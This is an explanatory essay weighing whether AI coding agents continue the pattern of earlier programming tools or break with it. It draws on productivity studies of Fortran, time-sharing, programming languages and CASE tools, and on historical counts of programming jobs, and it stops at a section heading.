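# AI and the work of programmers: another productivity tool, or a break in the profession?

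## Software work and the two views of what AI is doing to it

Software development is the work of making computer programs and keeping them running. The people who do it call themselves programmers, developers or software engineers, terms most writers use interchangeably. Since 2022 they have had tools built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and code and can generate both. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of professional developers had adopted such a tool by 2025 or wanted to.

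People disagree about what AI tools mean for the profession. The continuity view is that AI changes programming as earlier tools did, by removing routine work and leaving the profession intact or larger. The discontinuity view is that AI changes what programmers do, who can become one, or how many of them employers need, in a way no earlier tool did.

### How software gets made

Writing code is one of several stages in software work. Somebody first finds out what users need and decides what the software is required to do. The next stage is design, which settles how to divide the program into parts and how the parts exchange data. Developers then write the code, test whether it behaves as intended, and ask colleagues to review it. A release makes a version available to users, and maintenance, the repair and adaptation of software already in use, continues as long as anyone depends on it. Most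 teams repeat these stages many times, and the stages overlap a good deal.

Developers record their work in a version-control system, usually Git, and share it on a platform such as GitHub. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the units that researchers count there. A commit is a recorded set of related code changes that has a short description and can be reversed later. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for others to inspect before anyone merges it into the project. A release is a packaged, numbered version of the software with a list of changes.

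Suppose customers of an online shop complain that the checkout page rejects foreign postcodes. Someone on the team describes the problem in an "issue", an entry on a shared task list. A developer corrects the postcode rule in one commit, adds a test in another, and opens a pull request. A colleague notices that the page for delivery costs relies on the same rule and asks for a further change. The developer makes it, the colleague merges the pull request, and customers get the fix with the next release. A tool that wrote the first correction instantly would have saved some typing and perhaps some searching, but the colleague would still have asked for the change and customers would still have waited for the release.

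### Three generations of AI tool

GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely adopted AI coding assistant, in June 2022. It worked like autocomplete, suggesting the next lines as a developer typed, based on the code and comments already written. The developer accepted, edited or ignored each suggestion, and did everything else as before. ChatGPT came out that November, and many developers began copying code between a chat window and their editor.

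Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Cursor does this inside the code editor, and Claude Code does it from the command line. The developer watches the work as it happens, approves or rejects the changes, and remains responsible for fitting them into the project.

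A developer no longer has to watch an autonomous agent work. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced a version of Copilot that can be assigned an issue as a colleague would be. The agent works on a remote machine, edits and tests the code, and submits a draft pull request. The developer chooses the task, then merges the result, sends it back or drops it. Osmani's *The Factory Model*, an engineer's account of working this way, describes the human part as "defining outcomes and reviewing results." The line between autonomous and interactive agents has blurred, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work in either mode.

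Demirer and colleagues distinguish tools that make a person faster at a step from tools that produce the step's output for a person to review. Review limits the second kind, so a developer with time to check ten files gets ten usable files, however many the agent writes. As of May 2026, they classified the three generations as follows.

| Tool | Code | Files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
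|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | AI speeds up the developer | Developer alone | Developer alone | Developer alone |
| Interactive agent | AI produces, developer reviews | AI produces, developer reviews | AI speeds up the developer | Developer alone |
| Autonomous agent | AI produces, with some review or none | AI produces, with some review or none | AI produces, with some review or none | Developer alone |

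The placement is an assumption of the economic model, chosen to match how people use the tools. It still illustrates how quickly AI's reach grew, from lines of code to whole pull requests in under three years.

### The case for continuity

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the continuity view its most developed form in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026). They argue that if capable AI were enough to cause mass layoffs, the layoffs should have appeared in software, where AI is most capable, adoption has been exceptionally fast, and few regulations stand in the way. They examined prominent cases of layoffs attributed to AI and found other causes each time. The payments company Block, for instance, blamed AI for 4,000 layoffs, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and come under heavy financial pressure.

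Their explanation is that software work has three layers, deciding, executing and delivering, and that AI compresses the middle one. The outer two resist automation, and they argue that better models alone will not change this. Firing developers would also lose the unwritten knowledge that lets a company use AI well, so they expect any effect on jobs to come through slower hiring. They are cautiously optimistic about overall demand for software engineering but warn that individual careers may be unstable.

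The argument depends mostly on the claim about the outer layers, which is a forecast. The absence of mass layoffs by mid-2026 is evidence about the tools available then, but it is much weaker evidence about tools that could interview users or take a product through to release.

Another argument for the same view is historical. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026), a technology writer and programmer, argues that each generation of tools has hidden the layer beneath it, and that AI may now hide code itself. Dash does not expect this to be painless, because writing elegant code by hand may become a niche skill.

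### The case for a break

Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked on AI at Tesla and OpenAI, is the best-known proponent of the view that AI is a break in the profession. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* quotes him as writing in early 2026 that typing code into an editor had been the normal way to program since computers were invented, and that "that era is over." He had called the excitement about agents exaggerated as recently as October 2025, but models released that winter changed his mind. This is one very skilled programmer's account of his own projects.

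The academic versions give a reason why AI should differ in kind from earlier tools. Earlier attempts to automate software development needed exact instructions, and people had to fill any gaps. According to *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026), agents can work from incomplete descriptions in ordinary language and fill the gaps themselves. If so, people could stop engineering the software product and engineer the process that produces it.

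Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, divides the change into three parts. The unit of work moves from a piece of code to an agent's supervised workflow. Correctness becomes statistical, so a 94% success rate may be fine for one purpose and useless for another. Engineers also become responsible for the outcomes of work they did not do themselves. The point about correctness applies mainly to products that contain an agent, since a payroll program's tax calculations are still either right or wrong even if an agent wrote the program.

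Cao (2026), in *Agentic Software*, goes further and expects coding skill to become a commodity, with people acting as "intent architects" who specify goals and audit results. Cao works for an investment company. An earlier version of the paper was titled *The End of Software Engineering*, but the later version describes the discipline as expanding.

That retreat is typical. Karpathy says agents still need human direction, judgment and oversight, which sounds much like the outer layers of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich. Alenezi describes the relationship as "symbiosis, not substitution." Feldt (2026), in *The Semi-Executable Stack*, thinks agents will enlarge the field, since prompts, workflows and company policies now shape how systems behave and somebody has to engineer them. So the two camps largely agree about who does what today, but disagree about whether the human part will shrink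 as models improve and whether a person who does only that part is still practicing the same profession.

### Skills that a new technology builds on, and skills it destroys

In 1986 the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied technological discontinuities in older industries. They used the term for advances so large that no improvement to the old technology can keep it competitive, and they classified these advances by their effect on existing skills. Rothaermel and Hill (2005) quote their definitions in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*. A competence-enhancing discontinuity builds on existing know-how and does "not render obsolete skills required to master the old technology." A competence-destroying one requires "new skills, abilities and knowledge" to develop and make the product. Even a discontinuity in this sense is compatible with the continuity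 view if it enhances the skills people already have.

Electronic calculators show the destructive case. They made the engineering knowledge of the mechanical calculator firms worthless, and they also devalued those firms' repair and sales networks because they rarely needed servicing and sold through ordinary office suppliers. Drug companies fared better with biotechnology. It undercut their laboratory skills, but biotech start-ups needed partners with specialized assets that the drug companies already held, so they formed alliances. Rothaermel and Hill followed four industries over 26 years and found broad support for the idea that established firms suffer when anyone can buy the other things needed to bring a new technology to market, and gain when those things are specialized and hard to copy.

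For programmers, the theory suggests asking what a developer has besides the ability to write code, and whether it is scarce. Knowledge of a particular company's systems and customers would be equivalent to the drug companies' assets. The analogy is limited because Tushman and Anderson wrote about firms, which can replace their staff and survive, while a person whose skill loses its value has to retrain or leave. An industry can therefore prosper through a change that is very hard on the people in it.

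### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence could tell the views apart.

If AI is one more tool, it should raise programmers' output about as much as earlier tools did, and much of that gain should be lost between writing the code and releasing the product, because people still do the work in between. A break would mean gains well outside the historical range that also reach users.

Experienced developers should keep or widen their lead over beginners if AI enhances existing skill, while beginners should catch up if it replaces skill. Neither result is enough to predict who gets hired. Junior developers might speed up the most on a given task while their employer stops recruiting them, because senior staff can hand the same small tasks to an agent.

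*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) draws on a study that followed professional developers over time. In that study, 82% reported spending less time writing code, and the work shifted toward checking, which the researchers called "supervisory engineering work." This shift is compatible with both views. Stronger evidence for one or the other would be whether the tools also take over checking as models improve, or people keep doing it.

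**The number of jobs and the way into them.** Layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument, the effect should come through slower hiring, which layoff notices don't record. Since March 2025 New York State has asked companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor report that by late May 2026 one company had said yes, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Payroll records and job advertisements, broken down by age or experience, are better evidence.

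Obie Fernandez, a programmer quoted by Willison (2025), says autocomplete leaves a developer "fully in the driver's seat," while agents take over expressing ideas in code and leave the developer the judgment and intent. Developers who stop reading the code altogether would be in a new position, unless they have as much reason to trust an agent as they already have to trust a compiler, which translates their code into machine instructions.

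### Why productivity is hard to measure

Output is among the hardest of the five tests to apply, despite looking like the simplest, because researchers do not agree on what a developer's output is. Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, with a typical paper using about five. The measures included commits, lines of code, bugs, and how productive developers said they felt.

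Even findings about time, the most common category, are hard to compare across studies. Researchers have timed tasks in seconds or hours, and have also asked developers to rate their speed on a scale or describe it in an interview. These methods can all show whether work got faster or slower, but the sizes of the changes they find can rarely be compared. Survey answers can also be ambiguous, since a developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse.

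The choice of measure also affects the answer. Wittig and colleagues classified 71% of results based on developers' perceptions as positive, against 54.5% of results based on objective measures. Of the results reported as tendencies without a statistical test, 81.5% were positive, against 53.9% of those that were tested. These percentages count only the direction of results, not their size, and several results often come from a single paper. The review treats the comparison as exploratory. Still, the gap is wide enough that a developer's sense of working faster is weak evidence on its own.

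Differences between developers also make the results harder to interpret. Only 15 of the 27 papers that set out to study productivity discussed what else might explain their results, and just six mentioned experience, the factor raised most often. Juniors appeared to benefit more. Findings for seniors included smaller gains, no gains, a decline, and a benefit that only experienced developers got. Demirer and colleagues also point out that most published estimates concern autocomplete and chatbots, so they describe an earlier generation of tools than the agents that the argument for a break now relies on.

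## How much earlier tools speeded up programming

Judging whether AI raises programmers' output by more than earlier tools did requires figures for the earlier tools. The available figures measure different things: cost per instruction for the first compilers, hours of debugging for interactive terminals, and months of effort on whole projects for the tools of the 1990s. At best they give a rough range to compare with the newer results.

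### Compilers

Until about 1954, nearly all programmers wrote the machine's own instructions, either as bare codes or in assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. Memories were tiny, and many machines had no built-in arithmetic for numbers with fractions. John Backus, who led the IBM project that produced the Fortran language and its compiler, remembered this work fondly. Backus (1976) wrote that the programmer had to be "a resourceful inventor" who used every available trick to make a program run fast enough to justify its cost.

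The argument for a compiler was mainly about money. Backus (1981) reports in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that the programmers at a computer center cost at least as much as the computer, and that the computer spent a quarter to a half of its time on debugging. If the two costs were equal and debugging took half the computer's time, programming and debugging made up three-quarters of the total, and that share would rise as computers got cheaper.

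Fortran let a programmer write a formula in notation close to ordinary mathematics. The compiler chose the machine instructions, decided where to keep each number and organized the repeated steps. A single statement could calculate the root of a quadratic equation, and if the formula contained the same quantity twice, the compiled program calculated it only once. The programmer still had to choose the method of calculation.

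Few programmers believed that the Fortran compiler could produce efficient programs. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, and Backus recalled that promoters had credited some of them with almost human understanding when they only did clerical tasks, and did them clumsily. The Fortran team feared that users would reject the compiler if its programs ran at half the speed of hand-written ones, so it worked mainly on making them fast. The compiler took 18 person-years to build and reached customers in April 1957. Its output startled programmers who studied it. Backus and Heising (1964) judged that the compiled programs usually compared well with hand-coded ones if users wrote loops in the form the compiler handled best.

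The best-known figures come from a single job described in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957). After a one-day course and some time with the manual, a programmer wrote a program in four hours using 47 Fortran statements, which the computer turned into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but the programmer found the faulty statement, rewrote it and got a correct program. The programmer thought that writing it by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. By that estimate, Fortran cut the working hours to about a sixth, but the three days were a guess and the four hours leave out the course. The paper also warns that one case chosen by a system's own makers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

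Better evidence came the next year from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of programming and machine time. Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that each debugged instruction cost the firm about a quarter as much when it came from a Fortran program. The comparison is reasonable because Fortran and assembly produced programs of about the same length for the same job, though nothing ensured that the Fortran jobs were as hard as the others. The average Fortran statement produced seven machine instructions, compared with about 21 in the showcase example.

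The fourfold gain applied only to writing and debugging, which usually made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem in assembly language. Compiled programs ran at about the same speed as assembly programs, so the other costs stayed roughly the same. Cutting the programming cost to a quarter would therefore leave 44% to 63% of the original total, and the same money would pay for about 1.6 to 2.3 times as many solved problems. The figures for the first successful compiler already show the pattern that the continuity view expects of AI, in which the overall gain is smaller than the gain in coding.

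Programming time fell by more than cost did. Backus reported that programmers' elapsed time had often dropped by a factor of ten, but he did not give the records behind the figure. The Fortran compiler also spread quickly. A survey in April 1958, a year after its release, covered 26 centers with the IBM 704, the computer the team had built it for. Over half of them used Fortran for more than half of their problems.

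In the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, from a later session on Fortran's history, a user at General Motors' research laboratory recalled that with the first version of Fortran, programs of more than 300 to 400 statements were usually too expensive, because any correction meant compiling the whole program again. The second version largely removed this problem by letting programmers compile a program in pieces. The first compiler also gave programmers little help in finding errors, because the team's 1954 proposal had predicted that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging," a prediction Backus later called hopelessly optimistic.

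Cost ratios and comparisons of hours also miss programs that nobody would have written without the new tools. One group at IBM was using Fortran to write a program that proved theorems in geometry. It expected the program to need 3,000 to 4,800 statements and about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people doing such work thought it would have been virtually impossible in machine code.

Programmers applied the name "automatic programming" to different tools before and after Fortran. Backus recalled that in the early 1950s many used it for systems that merely let them write names in place of numerical codes and addresses. In 1958 he used it in the title of his report on Fortran. The software engineer David Parnas wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that the phrase had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the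 time.

### Interactive terminals

In the 1960s most programmers worked offline. They handed a job to the staff of a computer center, waited for the results, corrected the errors and handed it in again. Time-sharing systems let them work online, at a terminal connected to the machine. The computer gave each user a fraction of a second in turn, so quickly that everyone seemed to have it to themselves. Working online spared programmers the wait and the effort of remembering the problem when the results came back. Critics thought programmers would become careless when they could try things so easily.

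Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, compared debugging online with debugging offline. They believed they were the first to measure programmers on standard tasks under controlled conditions. Their employer, the System Development Corporation, ran one of the early time-sharing systems, and the US Defense Department's research agency paid for the work. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs. One interpreted algebraic equations typed at a terminal, and the other found the only path through a maze of 400 cells. The researchers randomly assigned each person one program to debug online and the other to debug offline, where the results of each run came back after two hours. Everyone wrote the first draft offline, so the trial measured only debugging. Debugging ended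 when the program handled a standard set of test inputs without error.

In a second trial, nine trainees debugged two easier programs, one that sorted numbers and one that solved a puzzle with four marked cubes. Trainees working offline had to leave the system after every run and usually waited minutes for another turn.

| Group and program | Mean hours online | Mean hours offline | Offline time as a multiple of online |
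|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, algebra | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 |
| Experienced, maze | 4.0 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| Trainees, sorting | 0.71 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Trainees, cube puzzle | 9.2 | 13.6 | 1.5 |

Online debugging was faster in all four comparisons, but so few people took part that the size of the gain is very uncertain. Among the experienced programmers, the difference was statistically significant at the usual level only after Sackman and colleagues transformed the hours and adjusted for each person's coding skill. For the trainees, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in raw hours about 13% of the time. We can't tell from the table whether beginners or experienced programmers gained more, because the two groups had different tasks and a different kind of waiting.

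The experienced programmers' hours also included the two-hour waits for offline results, which in an ordinary job they could have spent on other work, so part of the online lead came from the delay. Sackman and colleagues noted that the lead might vanish if offline results came back at once, though the trainees' lead was considerably larger than their waiting time.

In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, an early response to the first report on the experienced programmers, Lampson thought that the trial might understate what a terminal could do because the software was awkward. Changing one line meant recompiling the whole program, which kept a person at the terminal for 10 or 15 minutes. On better systems the same change took about ten seconds. Lampson also thought the sample was too small, and the spread too large, for the numbers to be more than qualitative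 indications.

Another criticism was that the programmers were not all comparable. Three of the twelve had worked in machine language and the other nine in a high-level one, and one of the nine had never used time-sharing. In 1981 Dickey's *Programmer Variability* reanalyzed the original data for only the eight who were comparable. They debugged 2.53 times faster online, which Dickey attributed mainly to the two-hour wait.

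A much larger trial had a less favorable result. The US Air Force Academy compared time-sharing with offline work on 415 cadets taking an introductory course, who all had the same computer, the same language and the same 12 problems. *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973) reported that the cadets took equally long to finish the problems either way. Offline work was easier for beginners with well-defined problems, while time-sharing suited more skilled users on open-ended ones. The cadets still preferred time-sharing, an early case of the gap between liking a tool and working faster with it that Wittig and colleagues found in research on AI assistants.

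Terminals have since replaced nearly all offline programming of this kind. But experienced programmers gained more from them, whereas the usual finding for AI autocomplete tools is that juniors appear to benefit more. A tool that answers quickly mostly helps people who know what to ask next, while one that proposes the code may help people who don't.

### How much programmers differ

Sackman and colleagues thought their most important practical finding was how much individual programmers differed, rather than the effect of terminals. The slowest of the twelve programmers took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Textbooks and trade magazines repeated that ratio for decades as proof that some programmers are worth ten or twenty others.

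Dickey pointed out that the person who needed 170 hours was working offline in machine language, while the one who needed 6 was working online in a high-level language. Allowing for these differences, Dickey attributed a range of only about 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, got higher figures from the same experiment, 14 to 1 within a single working condition and 9.5 to 1 without the machine-language programmers. Construx's *Origins of 10X* defends the idea that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the worst. It accepts that mixing the languages was a flaw but maintains that large differences remain after allowing for it.

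Prechelt had a more basic objection, that the ratio between the slowest and fastest person's times grows as more people take part. He instead split each group into a faster and a slower half and compared the middle person of each. He collected work times from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, with 1,491 measurements of 614 people. The typical person in the slower half took about twice as long as the one in the faster half. In a field study of 166 professionals from 35 organizations, which he cites for comparison, the ratio was 1.9.

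Twofold may be too low an estimate of the typical difference between working programmers. Most of the people in the larger collection were computer science students with similar training, and in many of the experiments participants could finish sooner by accepting a worse result. Still, even a twofold difference is as large as many of the effects researchers have found for tools, which makes a tool's effect very hard to see in a small group.

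### Languages after Fortran

The usual figure for high-level languages comes from Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's operating system for the System/360 computers. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986) he wrote that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, because they free the programmer from the details of the machine. The figure summarizes professional opinion and isn't based on measurement. It is close to the fourfold saving in the Service Bureau's records, though, and both concern the move away from machine-level code, which programmers could make only once.

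Later moves between languages brought smaller gains. In *An empirical comparison of seven programming languages* (2000), Prechelt compared 80 versions of a program that turned telephone numbers into words that are easier to remember. Some were written in C, C++ or Java, and others in the scripting languages Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl, which handle more of the bookkeeping, such as managing memory and keeping track of what type of data each name stands for. Writing the program in a scripting language took no more than half as long, and the result was about half the length. The scripts used more memory and some ran more slowly, so programmers were again saving their own time by using more machine time, which Fortran's designers had worked hard to avoid.

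The comparison was not randomized. Students in a supervised experiment wrote most of the C, C++ and Java versions, while volunteers from the internet wrote the scripting versions and timed themselves. People who volunteer to solve a puzzle in their favorite language may well be better than average at using it. Prechelt checked the reported times against the length of the programs and found them plausible, because both groups wrote a similar number of lines per hour.

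Differences between people using the same language were on average at least as large as the differences between languages. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) goes through the same data. Among the Java programmers alone, times ran from 3.8 to 63 hours, a 17-fold range. The 75th percentile was about 2.5 times the 25th, close to what Prechelt had found in the older experiments.

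### Design tools, editors and borrowed code

In the 1980s software companies began selling computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools. A developer drew diagrams of the data and the steps of a business process, and the tool checked them for consistency, stored them in a shared library and, in some products, generated the program. If the diagrams could replace the code, the tools would also speed up design work, which compilers had not done.

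Results varied widely. Rajiv Banker and Robert Kauffman's *Reuse and Productivity in Integrated CASE* (1991) studied 20 projects at a large investment bank that had built its own CASE system, and found a productivity gain of about ten to one. Banker and Kauffman attributed much of the gain to reuse, since developers built new applications from parts already in the shared library. The figure therefore reflects the bank's way of working at least as much as the tool. Few organizations had that discipline. Chris Kemerer's *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (1992) reported that a year after their introduction, 70% of CASE tools were never used and another 25% were used by just one group. Kemerer's explanation was that developers work more slowly while they learn, and managers who had expected an immediate gain gave up.

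An integrated development environment, or IDE, combines the editor, compiler and debugger in one program, underlines errors as the developer types, and offers to complete names. There are few direct measurements of how much time this saves, and developers don't always use the features they have. In *How we refactor, and how we know it* (2009), Emerson Murphy-Hill, Chris Parnin and Andrew Black studied refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Popular IDEs could make many of these changes automatically, but developers made about 90% of them by hand.

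The cost model COCOMO II, which Barry Boehm and colleagues published in full in 2000, includes an estimate of the combined effect of a project's software tools. It predicts effort from the size of the planned program, then multiplies it by factors for the product, the people and the working conditions. Boehm and colleagues set the factors by combining expert judgment with data from 161 projects. The factor for tools is 1.17 when they only edit, compile and debug, and 0.78 when they are mature and well integrated with the team's methods. A project that would take 100 months of work with average tools would therefore take 117 with the poorest and 78 with the best, a ratio of 1.5.

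Other factors in COCOMO II matter more than tools. Programmer ability has a range of about 1.8, and the ability of the analysts, who work out the requirements and the design, has a range of 2. The tool factor also leaves out the programming language, which affects the estimate mostly through program size, because the same product needs fewer lines in a more compact language. This is one reason the tool factor's range of 1.5 and Brooks's fivefold gain can both be about right. Another is that COCOMO II covers the effort of an entire project, including design, testing and management, on which a coding tool has little effect.

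Reusing code that other people have written may have saved more labor than any of these tools. Developers now build most products on open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), estimated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if none of it existed. The estimate assumes that companies would pay to replace what they now get free, so it doesn't show that reuse made any given developer 3.5 times as productive. But it suggests that reuse, like high-level languages, was one of the large historical gains. A language model that reproduces familiar solutions would partly be a substitute for libraries that developers can already download.

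### How far the figures can be trusted

Taken at face value, most of these figures are speedups of between 1.5 and 5 times, and the larger ones generally apply only to coding and debugging. An AI tool that doubled coding speed would therefore be in line with earlier tools. To stand out for its effect on output, it would have to speed up coding by much more than five times, or roughly double the speed of the whole process through to the finished product. A gain that earlier tools delivered over decades would also affect the profession differently if it came in three years.

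The range is uncertain. IBM reported the results for its own Fortran, and the System Development Corporation tested its own time-sharing system. Hardly any of the studies assigned the tool at random, and those that did were mostly tiny. In Prechelt's collection, the standard deviation of work times, a measure of their spread, is typically about half the average. By a common rule of thumb, a trial comparing two separate groups then needs about 16 people in each to have a good chance of detecting a tool that halves working time, and about 100 in each to detect one that saves a fifth. Sackman and colleagues had 12 programmers and 9 trainees, and having everyone work with and without time-sharing only partly made up for the small numbers. Studies this small could easily have missed modest gains, and the gains they did find may look larger than they were.

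Earlier tools also spread slowly, which makes their effect harder to measure. In the 1966 trial, nine years after Fortran's release, three of twelve experienced programmers still chose to work in machine language. Over the decades such changes took, computers became far cheaper, universities began to teach programming, and the programs people wanted grew much larger. Comparing programmers from before and after a tool's arrival therefore means comparing different people writing different software, and no later analysis can fully isolate the tool's contribution.

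## What earlier tools did to the number and kind of programming jobs

Programming got much faster between the 1950s and the 2010s, and the number of programmers grew enormously. Supporters of the continuity view often attribute the growth to the speed and expect AI to have the same effect. But computers also became far cheaper and more common in those decades, and some kinds of jobs in the field shrank or disappeared.

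### The counts

In 1958 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of programmers at "several thousand." *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958), a career guide, called the occupation one of the newest in the country. By 1970 there were 176,500 programmers, according to *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), plus 102,700 systems analysts, who worked out how a computer could handle a business or scientific problem.

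Early estimates of the number of programmers were rough. *Enumerating full-time programmers* estimated that only 180,000 people programmed full time in 1973, considerably fewer than earlier reports had suggested, and argued that colleges should ask whether so many programming courses were justified. The number of programming jobs then grew for decades.

The longest consistent series covers all information technology (IT) workers, including support staff, database administrators and managers as well as people who write software. In *Occupations in Information Technology*, Beckhusen (2016) converted the categories of each census since 1970 into those of 2010.

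| Year | IT workers | Share of labor force | Growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% | |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% | 74% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% | about 90% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% | about 130% |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | 2.5% | about 18% |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% | about 15% |

The group grew tenfold in 44 years. It grew fastest during the internet boom of the 1990s, and only as fast as the labor force in the decade after the boom collapsed.

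Figures for programmers alone are less reliable because the definitions keep changing. The 1970 census had three computer occupations, the 1980 census two, the 2000 census eight and the 2010 classification twelve. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99* warns of a "complete break in comparability" in January 2003, when the bureau introduced new categories in its monthly household survey. In a separate series, the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2019* combined software developers with quality assurance analysts, who test software, but *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* listed them separately. The May 2022 figure of 1,534,790 software developers is therefore not comparable with the 2019 count.

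Converting old categories into new ones only partly solves the problem. For example, Beckhusen's method estimates the number of computer network architects in 2000 by adding 26% of one old category to 2% of another. The totals are more reliable than the figures for any single job.

### Jobs that disappeared and jobs that changed names

The first division of labor in programming separated planning from coding. In the late 1940s Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann wrote what became the main textbooks on programming. They set out a six-step scheme, which they seem to have based on practice at ENIAC, an early electronic computer. According to Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process*, a planner, usually a male scientist, would do the first five steps, from stating the problem mathematically to working out how the machine would run through the calculation. A coder, on ENIAC almost always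 a woman, would then write out the calculation in a form the machine could read.

In practice the coders did much more. They often had to go back over the planner's analysis to finish the code, and they had to know the machine in detail to tell a programming error from a hardware fault. Some scientists left all six steps to them.

Coding survived as a separate job into the late 1950s, when coding clerks converted programmers' instructions into machine code. Paschell and Willis listed coding clerk as an occupation, but noted that many companies had none because their programmers also did the coding. Fortran was only a year old then, so compilers can't explain much of their absence. Employers had found it hard to separate transcription from the thinking around it.

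Compilers then took over most of the translation. Specialists in hand-written machine code lost much of their advantage, although official statistics never counted them separately. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, cites a 1965 briefing for managers by the computer maker Honeywell. Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could write more efficient code than the compiler for COBOL, a language designed for business, but questioned how many such programmers the average computer center needed.

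Keypunch operators, who recorded data by punching holes in cards, are a clearer case of workers whose job technology eliminated. In 1970, after two decades of growth, they were the largest computer occupation, with 300,000 people, and the one with the highest proportion of women. Critchlow and colleagues forecast a fall to 235,000 by 1980, mainly because new terminals let people such as airline ticket agents enter data as part of their own work. The occupation eventually disappeared along with punched cards.

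The most recent division is between "computer programmer" and "software developer." In the 2010 classification, a programmer writes, changes and tests code, working from specifications written by developers or others. A developer analyzes what users need and designs the software. By Beckhusen's figures, there were about 1.1 million developers and 440,000 programmers in 2014.

There had once been more programmers. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the bureau's household survey, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 485,000 in 2007. Data USA's *Computer programmers*, which isn't limited to full-time employees, shows 427,639 in 2018. The divergence seems to have started earlier. In Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006), the number of technicians and programmers fell from 800,000 to 700,000 between 1990 and 2000, while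 the number of mathematicians and information technologists rose from 784,000 to 1.9 million.

Part of the fall is due to relabeling. In *How many programmers are there?* (The Computer Boys), the historian Nathan Ensmenger thinks statisticians moved some programmers into new categories after 2000. About a fifth of programmers in 2014 were over 54, while web developers were among the youngest IT workers, so newcomers were probably entering under newer titles. Even so, the job defined by turning specifications into code shrank, while the one that includes deciding what to build grew. This happened well before AI could write code, and it is what Narayanan and Kapoor's account of software work would predict.

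### Software without programmers

Companies have repeatedly promised that customers would soon be able to write software without programmers. Ensmenger and Aspray report that General Electric claimed its G-WIZ compiler would let managers do their own programming, and that there were similar claims for Fortran and COBOL. IBM advertised its language PL/1 by asking whether "a young girl with no previous programming experience" could use it to handle business and scientific applications.

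COBOL's statements resembled English, and some people hoped that managers could read the programs and hire cheaper staff to write them. According to a review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), people also expected the new languages to help skilled programmers deliver difficult systems on time, but the languages fell short of both hopes. COBOL did make programming more accessible. Haldar writes that companies could train ordinary employees to write useful COBOL in a few months. Those employees became programmers, so a language that was supposed to make programmers unnecessary increased their number.

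Critchlow and colleagues interviewed officials at seven computer manufacturers, most of whom expected the next tools, ready-made programs and simpler languages, to reduce the demand for programmers or slow its growth. One thought that "software that can write software" would stabilize the number of programmers. The researchers forecast that the combined number of programmers and analysts would grow by 49% during the 1970s. That was probably too low, since Beckhusen found that the number of IT workers, a wider group, grew by 74%.

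*Application Development Without Programmers*, a book the consultant James Martin published in the early 1980s, promoted what the industry called fourth-generation languages. In these languages, a user describes the report or data wanted and leaves the steps to the computer. Many office workers did learn to produce their own reports. Visual Basic, which Microsoft released in 1991, let people draw windows and buttons on the screen and attach short pieces of code to them. Hobbyists and office staff built many small applications with it, and professional developers adopted it too. Low-code tools, a label that dates from the 2010s, let users assemble forms and approval processes from ready-made components, but companies still commonly use developers to connect the results to their other systems.

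These tools did let more people write software, mostly small programs for themselves or their departments. The spreadsheet probably did the most, since millions of people write formulas in one without thinking of it as programming. When other people came to depend on such a program, someone had to test, secure and maintain it, and that often became a professional's job. In 1965 the computer engineer Willis Ware wrote that better languages "will not shorten the intellectual activity, the thinking, the analysis" that programming requires. We can't tell from the job counts how many more programmers companies would have hired if users had written nothing themselves.

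### Kraft's prediction of routine work

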